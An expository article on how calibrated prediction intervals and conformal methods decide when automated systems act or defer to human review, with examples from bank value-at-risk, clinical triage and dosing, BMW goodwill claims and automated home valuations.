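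Better models might not have helped much. Abboud and colleagues applied several standard VaR models to a simple mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation missed nine times in the quarter, and a GARCH model with daily updates still missed six times. The market's behaviour had changed in a way GARCH couldn't have learned in advance. The model's estimated response to a recent shock rose from 0.29 before the worst weeks to 0.39 afterwards, so the earlier estimate understated how much one bad day raised the risk of another.

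This qualifies Schmitt's finding about GARCH. A forecaster that tracks volatility can have few misses on volatile days over seven years and still fail repeatedly in the worst few weeks. A conformal buffer, which the models in the banking study lacked, might have prevented some of the misses. But a buffer is calculated from past errors, and some of the price moves had no recent precedent. The VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day, whereas the threshold for the worst 1% of days in 2007–2009 was a rise of 7.0 points. The S&P 500's largest one-day fall was 12%, or 1,200 basis points. The highest average bound in the table of Schmitt's results is 521 basis points, though the bounds were probably well above their averages by the time of that fall.

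Clustering made some of the misses predictable. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that a trading desk's misses over the past ten business days helped forecast further ones, as did the level of the VIX, and that past misses became more informative during the crisis. If the bounds had been well calibrated at each step, neither past misses nor the VIX would have helped forecast new misses.

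In quieter periods, banks' bounds appear to be too high. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that about three dozen US banks had at most seven misses in total in any quarter from mid-2020 to autumn 2021. A 1% miss rate would have produced more than 20 per quarter. Years of excessive caution can offset a cluster of misses in the long-run average, but the bank still bears the losses from that cluster.

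In March 2020, the banks' profits from new trades more than covered their losses on existing positions. VaR leaves out those profits because it assumes that a bank holds yesterday's portfolio all day. Regulators then excluded the misses from 6 to 27 March when they set capital requirements. Abboud and colleagues point out that in 2008, by contrast, trading dried up and banks had no such profits to offset their losses. The harm from a run of misses therefore depends on whether the decision-maker can still act during the run.

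### What value-at-risk leaves out

VaR doesn't measure how large losses are beyond the bound. Suppose two portfolios each have a VaR of $10 million at the 99% level. On the worst 1% of days, the first loses $12 million on average and the second loses $80 million. Both have the same miss rate, so an auditor who only counts misses can't tell them apart.

Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond the VaR level, so it is $12 million for the first portfolio and $80 million for the second. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted it after the 2008 financial crisis and describes it as a remedy for VaR's weakness in measuring extreme losses. FSI's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) explains that weaknesses in the earlier rules had left banks with far too little capital for their trading positions.

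Under the current standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements, banks that use their own models must calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level. For normally distributed losses, this nearly equals VaR at 99% (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33). The change from VaR mainly affects portfolios whose extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution would imply.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate and check. A year of 250 trading days contains only about six losses beyond the 97.5% level, and one extreme day can dominate their average. Abboud and colleagues note that regulators still test banks' expected-shortfall models by counting VaR misses. Expected shortfall also averages over bad days, so it doesn't show whether they are spread out or all fall in the same month.

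### Harm that later successes can't offset

Average coverage makes more sense for a bank than for a patient. A bank can offset one day's loss with another day's profit, provided it survives the loss. If a patient has a brain injury after hours of very low glucose, accurate intervals the next day don't reverse it.

Accurate intervals for some patients can also hide misses for another. Suppose one ACI process serves 30 patients and makes 720 decisions a day, with a 90% coverage target that allows 72 misses. If one patient deteriorates and all 24 of that patient's intervals miss, the ward still has exactly 90% coverage that day if the other 29 patients have 48 misses between them.

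Running ACI separately for each patient would remove this kind of cancellation, but each run would start without any feedback from that patient. With a step size of 0.005, the guarantee would allow 23 misses in the first 24 hours. Most hospital stays are too short for the long-run average to offer much protection.

A single miss and a run of misses also call for different precautions. If harm builds up over several hours, the hospital can interrupt a run by having a nurse make the next three decisions after any miss. At 90% coverage, if misses were independent, the nurse would make between five and six extra decisions per patient per day, many of them after harmless misses. If one wrong decision can cause irreversible harm, this rule comes too late, so either the gate needs a wider safety margin before the first miss or a nurse has to approve every decision of that kind.

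## Whether coverage holds for the cases the machine acts on

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 cases using intervals with 95% coverage, so 50 intervals miss the true value. The machine acts on 400 cases and people decide the other 600. If 40 of the misses fall among the 400, the machine has acted on a wrong interval 10% of the time, twice the rate the hospital thought it had accepted. The other 10 misses fall among the 600 deferred cases, a rate of 1.7%, and matter less because a person made the decision.

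Selection-conditional coverage is coverage measured only on the cases a rule selects, such as those the machine acts on. Overall coverage limits it only loosely. If the overall miss rate is α and the machine acts on a share s of the cases, its miss rate on those cases can be as high as α/s. In the example, that limit is 5% divided by 40%, or 12.5%. A more cautious gate defers more of the hospital's cases, which lowers s and weakens the limit.

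When there are only two labels, a set that contains both can't miss. If no set is empty, every miss is therefore a set with one wrong label, and the machine acts on the one-label sets. At 90% coverage, a machine that acted on half of all cases would be wrong in 20% of the cases it acted on. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, show that for this reason adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can have acceptable coverage overall but far too many errors among the cases it classifies.

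If its probabilities are right, the expected-cost rule avoids the problem, because each case the machine acts on has an acceptably low chance of error. The problem can return when the probabilities are estimated, because a gate that picks the cases with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick those whose risk the model has underestimated. Decision calibration addresses this by checking the forecasts separately for each recommended action.

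### Deaths among patients released without review

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in a model that predicts whether people with lung cancer will die within two years. The model was trained on one group of patients, and they applied it to 123 others, 28 of whom had died. The gate released a patient without review only if the prediction set contained survival alone. The coverage target was 90%, and the results are averages over 200 random splits of the data.

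At first the gate sent every patient to review. Li and colleagues then lowered the model's probabilities to match the death rate in the new group, and the share of patients sent to review fell to 42.5%. Coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system now released without review 39% of the patients who died.

A 90% coverage target applies to all patients together, so the 10% of misses it allows could all be patients who died. When 22.8% of patients die, the target ensures only that the set includes death for 56.1% of them.

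A limit on wrong releases might not have caught the problem either. About 15% of the released patients died, so a hospital that tolerated that rate would have approved the system. Selection-conditional coverage concerns this 15%, while the 39% is the share of deaths that the system failed to send to review. To limit that share, a hospital has to calibrate on patients who died.

Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each outcome. The system then released only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. A 90% threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, and the calibration sets of 31 patients contained about seven on average. With fewer than nine, every prediction set includes death, so the system can't release anyone.

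These percentages are rough because each test set contained only about 14 deaths. The problem may also have had causes other than the adjustment to the probabilities. A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released 41% of the patients who died, both before and after the adjustment.

### StratCP

Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, present StratCP, a method from February 2026 that gives one guarantee for the cases the machine acts on and another for those it defers. It processes new patients in batches and needs past patients whose diagnoses are known. The hospital chooses a budget for wrong calls, such as 5%. The method then works as follows:

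1. Record how confident the model is in its call for each past and new patient.
2. Give each new patient a conformal p-value, (1 + W)/(n + 1). Here n is the number of past patients, and W is the number of them for whom the model was at least as confident and wrong.
3. Sort the p-values of the m new patients. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and act on those k patients.
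4. Defer the rest, and build their prediction sets using only past patients whom the same rule would have deferred.

In an invented example, a hospital has 999 past patients and a batch of 200 new ones. The model made wrong calls on 19 past patients at or above a certain confidence level, so a new patient at that level has a p-value of 20/1,000, or 0.02. The hospital should expect about 2% of the batch, or four patients, to get a wrong call with at least that much confidence. If 80 new patients reach that level, about four of those calls will be wrong, which just meets the 5% limit. If only 50 reach it, the expected share of wrong calls is 8%, and the hospital has to raise the confidence level required for automated decisions.

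The budget limits the expected share of wrong calls, known as the false discovery rate. A particular batch can exceed it by chance.

Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a threshold based on all past patients, including many easy cases, would make the deferred patients' sets too small. Because StratCP uses only similar past patients, reviewers can expect a 95% set to contain the right diagnosis in 95% of deferred cases. StratCP can also favour related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease, when it builds a set, without changing the coverage guarantee.

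### Tests on tumours and eye disease

The Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes tests that allowed an error rate of up to 5%. In one, a model used microscope images of brain tumours to predict whether they had a mutation in an IDH gene, which is normally detected with a laboratory test. When predictions were acted on whenever standard conformal prediction gave a set with a single label, 9.6% of the IDH-mutant predictions were wrong. With StratCP, 4.6% were wrong.

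In another test, the methods selected patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, who were predicted to live at least 18 months. The prediction was correct for 95.4% of the patients StratCP selected, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simple threshold on the model's prediction. Standard conformal prediction selected too few patients to be of much use, an average of 2.1 compared with 36.6 for StratCP.

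Standard conformal prediction sometimes stays within the error budget. In a test with 39 eye conditions, only 4.0% of its calls were wrong. StratCP got 4.8% wrong but acted on an average of 119.2 patients, compared with 97.5 for the standard method. The larger number of labels may explain why the result differs from the IDH test. With more labels, sets that contain several labels can also miss the correct one, so fewer of the misses fall on single-label sets.

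Another 2026 paper with the same main title, *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to models of health records for tasks such as predicting pancreatic cancer and length of stay. The gains were largest for rarer and more serious outcomes.

The hospital still has to decide whether a 5% error rate is sensible. Jin and colleagues estimate that diagnosing one common type of brain tumour from images alone saves about $1,650 and 8.7 laboratory days per case. At that error rate, one in 20 diagnoses would be wrong, so the hospital would save about $33,000 for each wrong diagnosis. If laboratory tests never erred and the time saved had no value, accepting a 5% error rate would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis cost less than $33,000.

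All these tests were retrospective and used batches of patients, and Jin and colleagues list prospective trials as future work. The guarantee also requires labelled past cases from the hospital that will use the system, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital that relied on another hospital's records.

### When cases arrive one at a time

A ward that decides every hour can't wait for a batch. For decisions made in sequence, the counterpart of the share of wrong calls is the false coverage proportion:

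FCP(T) = (misses among acted-on cases up to step T) / (acted-on cases up to step T).

It counts as zero until the machine has acted at least once. Its expected value is the false coverage rate.

*CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods in a simulation with a target miss rate of 10%. By step 900 of the illustrated run, ordinary conformal intervals had missed 20.95% of the selected outcomes. LORD-CI, an older correction, had missed only 1.59%, but its intervals were excessively wide. The paper's own method, also called CAP, had missed 7.62% with the shortest intervals of the three.

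The natural correction is to calibrate on past cases that today's rule would also have selected. This works if the rule never changes. If the rule depends on earlier decisions, past cases helped determine it but today's case didn't, so today's case is no longer exchangeable with them.

Suppose a hospital at first lets the machine act only on steady patients, then lets it act on everyone once it has handled at least 17 of the last 20 patients. Because the rule requires most of those 20 to have been steady, they tend to be steadier than the next patient, who is an ordinary draw from the ward. Steady patients have small forecast errors, so intervals calibrated on those 20 will be too narrow on average for the next patient.

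CAP also checks each past case, keeping it only if the rule in force when that case arrived would have made the same decision about today's case. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found that this isn't enough to guarantee selection-conditional coverage, contrary to what Bao and colleagues had claimed. The counting argument behind conformal prediction holds only if all the calibration cases are interchangeable. CAP doesn't ensure this because it only compares each past case with today's, and swapping two past cases can still change the decisions that followed.

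Their correction, EXPRESS, keeps a past case only if today's rule would select it and every earlier rule would have treated it the same way as today's case. Swapping any of the remaining cases would then change no decisions. In the example, EXPRESS compares each patient only with others of the same type, steady or erratic. But at most three of the last 20 patients were erratic, which is too few for a finite 90% interval, so an erratic patient gets an unbounded interval if the hospital has no other records.

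In one of Sale and Ramdas's simulations, which had only 30 calibration cases to draw on, EXPRESS met its coverage target exactly, but about 17.7% of its intervals were infinite. A variant that looks back over only the last few steps reduces this problem. A hospital can also calibrate only on cases it collected before the system started. This is valid if those cases did not influence the rule, but the calibration set then never grows.

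The EXPRESS guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable and that the rule uses only the current input and past decisions. A gate that becomes stricter after a miss breaks the second assumption, because it uses past outcomes. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) removes that restriction with a method called PEMI. To decide whether a glucose value of 70 belongs in today's interval, PEMI treats 70 as today's outcome and shuffles the whole record many times. It keeps only the shuffles in which the gate would still have selected the final case. The interval includes 70 unless its error is unusually large compared with the final errors in those shuffles.

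PEMI allows any selection rule as long as the data are exchangeable. In tests on drug-discovery data, it produced unbounded intervals less often than EXPRESS. Its general form can require too much computation when the outcome is continuous, so Zheng and Jin work out faster versions for several common selection rules.

### Updating only when the machine acts

None of these corrections covers hourly readings from one patient, which aren't exchangeable. ACI can handle such data, but it lets hits on deferred cases make up for misses on the cases where the machine acted. Humbert and colleagues change this by updating the error threshold, q, only after the machine acts:

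q(t+1) = q(t) + γ(err(t) − α).

Here err(t) and γ have the same meaning as in ACI. If the error scores lie between 0 and 1 and γ is fixed, then after N acted-on cases

FCP ≤ α + (1 + γ)/(Nγ).

The bound holds for any sequence of data. With γ = 0.05, the extra term is 21/N, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 acted-on cases. Deferred cases don't count towards N, so a machine that acts in one hour out of ten would need about 14 months with a single patient to reach 1,000. Humbert and colleagues also prove that, for independent cases from a stable population, the miss probability at each acted-on step approaches the target if the step size shrinks suitably and further conditions hold.

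The update requires outcomes only from cases where the machine acted. This suits a lender, who has no outcomes for rejected applicants. But the method also requires each outcome before the next decision, and loans take longer than that to repay.

The method can also stop permanently. If the gate defers whenever the interval is too wide, then after enough misses the threshold q reaches its maximum and the machine defers every case. Because q is updated only when the machine acts, it never changes again. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method with a guarantee for arbitrary data has this problem if its gate depends on the interval and its sets are informative. They suggest restarting with all the data collected so far. However, the bound applies to each run separately, so the total number of excess misses allowed grows with each restart.

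### A guarantee for each action

When a system chooses among several actions, its coverage can meet the target overall but be poor for the riskiest action. If it orders surgery for 50 patients out of 1,000, its intervals could miss the true outcome for 40 of those 50 and still have 95% coverage overall. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues require the coverage target to hold separately for each group of patients who receive the same action.

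Calibrating coverage separately for each action is circular, because the prediction set determines the action and the action determines which group's coverage the patient counts towards. The decision rule picks the action with the best worst case across the conditions in the set. If coverage among surgery patients is too low, the designer might enlarge their sets. Some of the larger sets will include a condition that surgery would make worse, so those patients will move to further testing. Both groups will then have changed, and the designer will have to recalculate coverage for each.

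Their method, AC-RAC, gives each action a its own dial, λ(a). For each patient, it considers every coverage level t between 0 and 1 and finds the action with the highest floor at that level, meaning the result that the action should reach with probability t. It then chooses the level that maximises

floor + λ(a) × (t − (1 − α)).

Turning up an action's dial makes coverage more valuable compared with a high floor, so patients who receive that action get larger sets.

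For each past patient and action, the method also calculates the lowest dial setting at which the set would contain the patient's true outcome. Among patients who receive that action, the set contains the true outcome exactly when the dial is at or above this setting. Coverage for each action therefore depends on a single threshold, as in split conformal prediction. An algorithm adjusts all the dials together and recalculates every patient's action as the settings change.

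To extend the guarantee to a new patient, whose outcome is unknown, the algorithm adds the patient to the data with each possible outcome in turn. Each time, it readjusts its settings and keeps that outcome if it falls inside the resulting set. If past and new cases are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α for every action.

Coverage can be much higher than the target for rare actions. For independent cases, and with a technical condition to rule out ties, Zhu and colleagues show that it exceeds the target by at most

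(number of actions) / ((n + 1) × probability of the action).

With four actions and 2,000 past cases, this bound is 0.4 percentage points for an action that half of patients receive. For an action that 3% receive, it is 6.7 points, so with a 95% target it doesn't rule out coverage of 100%.

### What the extra guarantee costs

Zhu and colleagues tested AC-RAC on the earlier chest X-ray task, with a 95% target. It was the only method to reach the target for every action it used. It also made fewer critical errors than Risk-Averse Calibration, although its average worst-case score was slightly lower.

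The prediction sets grew slightly, from an average of 3.252 diagnoses to 3.373. With four possible diagnoses, both methods' sets rule out less than one on average, so a doctor would learn little from them about what was wrong with the patient. They can still support a decision, because each set lists the diagnoses for which the chosen action reaches its floor, and an action such as ordering more tests can be acceptable for several diagnoses.

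AC-RAC chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients. None of the comparison methods chose it, so their coverage for quarantine is undefined. Interpreting the coverage for an action therefore requires knowing how often the system takes that action.

On the film-recommendation task, AC-RAC again reached the target for both actions and made fewer critical errors, with about the same worst-case score as Risk-Averse Calibration.

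The theory behind the method is weaker than the earlier result for average coverage, which showed that choosing through prediction sets loses nothing. Zhu and colleagues prove that their best sets lead to decisions that meet the requirement for each action, but a rule that doesn't use sets might do better. Suppose one treatment is excellent for a few easy cases and bad for everyone else, while a safe default is reasonable for all. A rule that chooses patients directly could give the treatment only to the easy cases. The set-based rule has to guarantee coverage for whichever patients it assigns to the treatment based on its sets, so it may give the default to some patients who would have benefited from the treatment.

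The guarantee also requires a finite list of actions. An insulin dose can take any value in a range, so a hospital would have to round it to a few standard doses. A longer list allows more precise dosing but leaves fewer past cases for calibrating each dose.

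## How wide an interval can be and still be useful

A system can reach almost any coverage target by widening its intervals or adding labels to its prediction sets. Wider intervals require a bank to hold more capital. They also make a review gate defer more cases to humans, because a wider interval is more likely to include the decision threshold.

### Coverage and workload

If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the half-width of an interval is 1.28 standard deviations at 80% coverage, 1.64 at 90%, 1.96 at 95% and 2.58 at 99%. Suppose the glucose ward's system makes 720 decisions a day, and its forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 4 standard deviations from the danger line. The gate defers a case to staff whenever the interval includes the line, so at 80% coverage it defers 1.28/4, or 32%, of cases. When the system acts on its own, it is wrong if the patient's glucose turns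 out to be on the other side of the line from the forecast.

| Coverage target | Half-width (standard deviations) | Share deferred | Reviews per day | Wrong machine decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 32% | 231 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 41% | 296 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 49% | 353 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 64% | 464 | 0.3 |

Preventing each additional wrong decision takes more reviews as coverage rises. If nurses never err, raising coverage from 80% to 90% takes about 14 extra reviews for each wrong decision prevented. Going from 90% to 95% takes about 28, and going from 95% to 99% takes 78.

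The number of nurses stays the same whatever the coverage target. If a review takes five minutes, one nurse on duty around the clock can review 288 decisions a day, or 40% of them. The interval's half-width can be at most 1.6 standard deviations, so the highest coverage the ward can support is 89%. With a 99% target, 176 calls a day would go unanswered, and nurses who get too many needless calls may start to ignore them.

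Lower coverage targets are less risky than they sound. At 80% coverage, one interval in five misses the true value, but the machine is wrong in fewer than 2% of the decisions it makes, because most misses don't cross the danger line. That error rate depends on where the forecasts lie. If they were all just far enough from the line for the machine to act, it would be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

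### Automating a carmaker's goodwill claims

Real decisions at BMW show a similar pattern. Customers sometimes ask BMW to pay for a repair after the warranty has expired, and its experts decide separately what share of the labour and parts costs to cover, in steps of 10%. In *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2024) used 15,397 past requests to one of BMW's national sales companies to test how many a machine could handle.

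The first model predicts whether the company will pay none, part or all of the cost. If it predicts a partial payment, a second model predicts the percentage. The system decides a request automatically only if the first model's prediction set is small enough and, for partial payments, the second model's interval is narrow enough. The table shows the results for labour costs on 1,540 test requests.

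| Decided by the machine | Sent to experts | Machine decisions that differed from the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 1,540 (100%) | 0 | 124 |
| 1,235 (80%) | 305 | 45 |
| 1,063 (69%) | 477 | 23 |
| 795 (52%) | 745 | 5 |
| 305 (20%) | 1,235 | 0 |

Sending the first 305 requests to experts removed 79 disagreements, about one for every four reviews. Removing the last five disagreements took another 490 reviews, or 98 each. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that automating about 70% of requests might be a good compromise, since the automated decisions then matched the experts' 98% of the time on both labour and parts.

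A company can adjust the coverage target based on how many experts it has, but a high target can stop automation altogether. In a test that let the machine act only on a single label or a very narrow interval, every request went to a person when the target was 97% or higher.

Automated decisions can be accurate even when the coverage target is low. The parts system that automated 71% of requests had a target of only about 80% in its first stage. Lower targets produce more empty prediction sets, which count as misses but go to an expert, so many of the misses never become automated decisions.

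These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Haas and Hüllermeier tried 1,000 random combinations of settings and picked the best ones using the same requests they tested the system on. They also measured agreement with past human decisions, which weren't necessarily right. The experts had chosen 50% suspiciously often, perhaps as a default.

### Heavy tails and better forecasters

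The first table is based on normally distributed errors, but many forecasters have errors with heavy tails, so very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. Its half-widths at the same four targets are 0.95, 1.36, 1.84 and 3.37 standard deviations. Up to 95%, these intervals are narrower than the normal ones, but going from 95% to 99% makes them 84% wider. On the ward, that change would raise the deferral rate from 46% to 84%.

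With a given forecaster, a designer can sometimes narrow the intervals without losing coverage by fitting them better to each case. After that, raising coverage always widens the intervals, and only a better forecaster can improve both coverage and width. Suppose a new sensor halved the standard deviation of the ward's errors, while the forecasts still covered the same range of glucose values. A 99% interval would then be about as wide as an 80% interval was before, and the gate would defer 32% of cases instead of 64%.

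### Dosing in Parkinson's disease

On the ward, an interval only has to show whether the patient is above or below a threshold, but a doctor choosing a dose needs a narrow range. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction*, the work on Parkinson's medication that settled on an 80% target, shows how quickly a range can become too wide for choosing a dose.

The system has two stages. A classifier predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change, and a second model predicts by how much. The data cover 631 hospital patients at University of Florida Health. Doses are in levodopa equivalents, a common scale for different Parkinson's drugs.

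*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same patients, found no change in dose between visits in about 75% of cases. A system that always predicted "no change", with an interval of zero width, would have about 75% coverage over all patients. The main tests in *CASCADE* avoid this problem by using only patients whose dose did change.

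The interval lengths are on a logarithmic scale of percentage changes. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues interpret a length of 0.075 as plus or minus 3.75% of the current dose. The table applies the same approximate conversion to *CASCADE*'s results for standard conformal intervals, for an example patient on 600 mg a day.

| Coverage target | Actual coverage | Length | Share of current dose | On 600 mg a day |
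|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.4% | 0.060 | ±3% | ±18 mg |
| 80% | 84.0% | 0.112 | ±6% | ±34 mg |
| 90% | 93.5% | 0.258 | ±13% | ±77 mg |
| 95% | 97.7% | 0.492 | ±25% | ±148 mg |

If the model's errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval would be about 1.5 times as long as an 80% interval. Here it was 4.4 times as long, so the model's predictions must usually be close but occasionally far off. The researchers rejected the 95% intervals based on their own judgement rather than a trial in which doctors used intervals of different widths.

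Accepting one miss in five means that, of ten patients whose dose changes, about two will need a dose outside the range. With heavy-tailed errors, some misses will be far outside it. Too little medication leaves patients with disabling movement symptoms, and too much can cause involuntary movements and psychiatric problems. A neurologist who treats the range as a starting point can correct a miss at a later appointment, typically within three to six months. A system that set doses by itself would leave the patient on the wrong dose until someone noticed.

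A hit doesn't prove the dose was right, either, because the outcome in these data is the dose doctors gave. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues cite earlier findings of medication errors in more than 70% of hospital admissions of people with Parkinson's.

A hospital should also expect longer intervals than those in the table, because it can't know in advance whose dose will change. *CASCADE* includes a further test on patients whom the classifier expected to need a change. At an 80% target, the standard intervals for these patients were 0.662 long, or about ±33%, probably because the dose model makes large errors on patients whom the classifier has flagged by mistake. In the 2025 paper, Diaz-Rincon and colleagues had judged intervals of ±34% less practical for planning four years ahead, even though they covered every outcome. Lowering the target to 80% may therefore not be enough to make the intervals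 useful.

The quality of the forecaster affected the length of the intervals more than the target did. Replacing the main models with simple linear ones made the intervals at an 80% target 1.649 long, nearly 15 times their original length.

*CASCADE*'s own method expresses the probability that a patient needs a change as a range, and widens that patient's dose interval when the range is wide. The intervals shrank to 0.069 for the third of patients with the least uncertainty and grew to 0.292 for the third with the most.

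However, coverage in the most certain third was only 69.7%. A gate that acted on narrow intervals would act mostly on these patients, and about three in ten of their intervals would miss the true value. When the researchers calibrated each third separately, coverage was at least 80% in every third, and the average interval length was 0.118, down from 0.148 with the main method. Separate calibration looks like the better basis for a gate, although it gave the most certain patients longer intervals, at 0.090. The system doesn't yet defer any cases, but the researchers plan to add that.

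### Home valuations and their confidence scores

Mortgage lenders have long used the uncertainty of an automated home valuation to decide whether to send an appraiser. Automated valuation models estimate a home's market value from past sales and property records, which is quicker and cheaper than an appraisal. *Metrics Matter* (Gordon, 2005) explains how lenders should judge these estimates. Gordon was director of collateral modelling at Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from US lenders.

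The key measure is the forecast standard deviation, which is the expected standard deviation of the proportional difference between the estimate and the eventual sale price. If a model's estimate for a home is $300,000 and the forecast standard deviation is 10%, the sale price should be between $270,000 and $330,000 about 68% of the time, and between about $250,000 and $350,000 about 90% of the time.

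Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data through the LPA Feedback Certificate* (2023) assigns high confidence to automated home valuations with a forecast standard deviation of up to 13%, medium confidence up to 20%, and low confidence up to 40%. Freddie Mac's *Property eligibility and valuation for Enhanced Relief Refinance® Mortgages* (2018) applied the 20% cutoff to a refinancing programme. A lender could rely on the automated value only if its forecast standard deviation was within that limit and the property met several other conditions. Otherwise, an appraiser had to inspect the home inside and out.

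At that limit, an 80% interval is about ±26%, slightly wider than the dosing intervals that *CASCADE* rejected. Whether that is too wide for a lender depends on the size of the loan, which a cutoff on width ignores. Suppose a lender will lend up to 80% of a home's value, and two borrowers each have a home with an automated value of $300,000.

- The first borrower wants $225,000, so the home must be worth at least $281,250. With a forecast standard deviation of 10% and normal errors, there is a 27% chance that it is worth less.
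- The second borrower wants $150,000, so the home must be worth at least $187,500. Even with a forecast standard deviation of 20%, there is only a 3% chance that it is worth less.

A lender that accepted only high-confidence values would approve the first loan without an appraisal and send an appraiser to the second home. Gordon points out that the forecast standard deviation lets a lender calculate the probability and size of a loss, so the lender could use those to decide which loans need an appraisal instead. A company that buys homes at prices based on its own estimates, as Zillow did, doesn't have the safety margin that a lender has on a small loan.

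### Checking the stated uncertainty

A lender can test a model's forecast standard deviations by counting how many sale prices fall within a range around each estimate, much as an auditor would check conformal intervals. Because the lender bases each range on that home's own forecast standard deviation, it can pool all the homes in one test. About 68% of prices should fall within one standard deviation of the estimate, 80% within 1.28 and 90% within 1.65. Gordon recommends using sales too recent to appear in public records, so that the model can't already have used the prices.

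Lenders that have only confidence levels can use a rougher test, which checks whether at least 68% of high-confidence values are within 13% of the price. This test can miss serious overconfidence. Suppose a model reports an uncertainty of 8% for every home when the true figure is 13%. It passes the rough test because 68% of its values are within 13% of the price, but it fails the individual test because only 46% are within 8%.

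US lenders now have a legal duty to check their models. In *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, six federal agencies, the OCC, Federal Reserve Board, FDIC, NCUA, CFPB and FHFA, require controls designed to do five things:

1. Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates.
2. Guard against tampering with the data.
3. Try to prevent conflicts of interest.
4. Include tests and reviews of randomly chosen estimates.
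5. Comply with nondiscrimination laws.

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). It covers decisions about lending and about packaging mortgages for investors, but not the monitoring of existing loans. It applies to lenders and issuers of mortgage securities, not to the companies that build the models. The agencies deliberately left the details to each institution, so the rule doesn't set a maximum interval width, a minimum coverage or a cutoff for when to call an appraiser.

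### A common confidence score

Until recently, lenders also had trouble comparing one model's confidence with another's. Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*, gives the example of three companies that rate their confidence in the value of the same home as "92", "B" and "High". In August 2025, MISMO, the US mortgage industry's standards body, released a common score (MISMO, 2025). It expresses confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the estimate is within 10% of market value. MISMO's Jonathan Kearns told Dohnert that the forecast standard deviation was too complex for widespread use.

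A conformal method fixes the coverage and reports the width, whereas the common score fixes the width at ±10% and reports a percentage. If that percentage is the probability that the estimate is within the range, and errors are normal, a score of 80% corresponds to a forecast standard deviation of 7.8%. On the same assumptions, Freddie Mac's limit for high confidence, a standard deviation of 13%, corresponds to a score of only about 56%, and its limit for medium confidence to about 38%. Using a single range makes companies easier to compare, but a lender that can tolerate an error of 30% has to assume a shape for the errors to work out the probability that an estimate is within 30%.

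In April 2026, MISMO (2026) finalized the standard and named six companies that had started using it. Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) explains that the score could help lenders set clearer thresholds for ordering an appraisal, but doesn't make any model more accurate. Confidence will still be low in rural areas, in markets with few sales and for unusual homes. A low score means the home needs a closer look, but the estimate may still be right.

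Lenders may not have enough appraisers for that closer look. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) describes two US lenders that rely on appraisal waivers and in-house teams to avoid delays and higher fees as the ageing workforce shrinks. A shortage of appraisers can lead lenders to send fewer homes to human review even if the valuation models haven't improved.

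It is also unclear how much accuracy a full inspection adds. Cotality, one of the six companies using the common score, analyzed 1.17 million Australian lending records (Martin, 2026, *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy*). Automated valuations and desktop valuations (done without a visit) were within 10% of a benchmark about as often as full inspections. But lenders probably send inspectors to the homes that are hardest to value, so similar overall accuracy doesn't show that an inspection is pointless for a home with a low score.

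### Sets that include unlikely labels

When the output is a category, even a short prediction set can mislead the person reading it. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, using images of cervical cells from a hospital in rural Kenya. Three neural networks sorted the images into four classes: normal, low-grade abnormality, high-grade abnormality and artefact (something other than a usable view of cells). Four experts independently labelled each of the 438 test images, so the researchers could compare each prediction set with the labels the experts considered plausible.

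With a 95% target, three conformal methods produced sets that contained the experts' majority label between 89% and 98% of the time, depending on the method and network. The sets averaged 1.6 to 2.5 labels. Most of these results would look acceptable by the usual measures.

The comparison with individual experts was less favourable. On average, 18% to 37% of the labels in a set were ones that no expert had chosen. Across all targets, sets exactly matched the experts' labels only about a third of the time. Some mismatch was inevitable, because the experts often disagreed and four people may not have named every plausible label. Still, a doctor who saw "high-grade abnormality" in a set might order further tests for a patient whom no expert considered at risk.

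Lower targets removed some of the unlikely labels. With an 80% target, the method that gave the smallest sets averaged just under one label per image, and the share of labels that no expert had chosen fell to between 14% and 17%. But its sets contained the majority label only 68% to 71% of the time, and some were empty.

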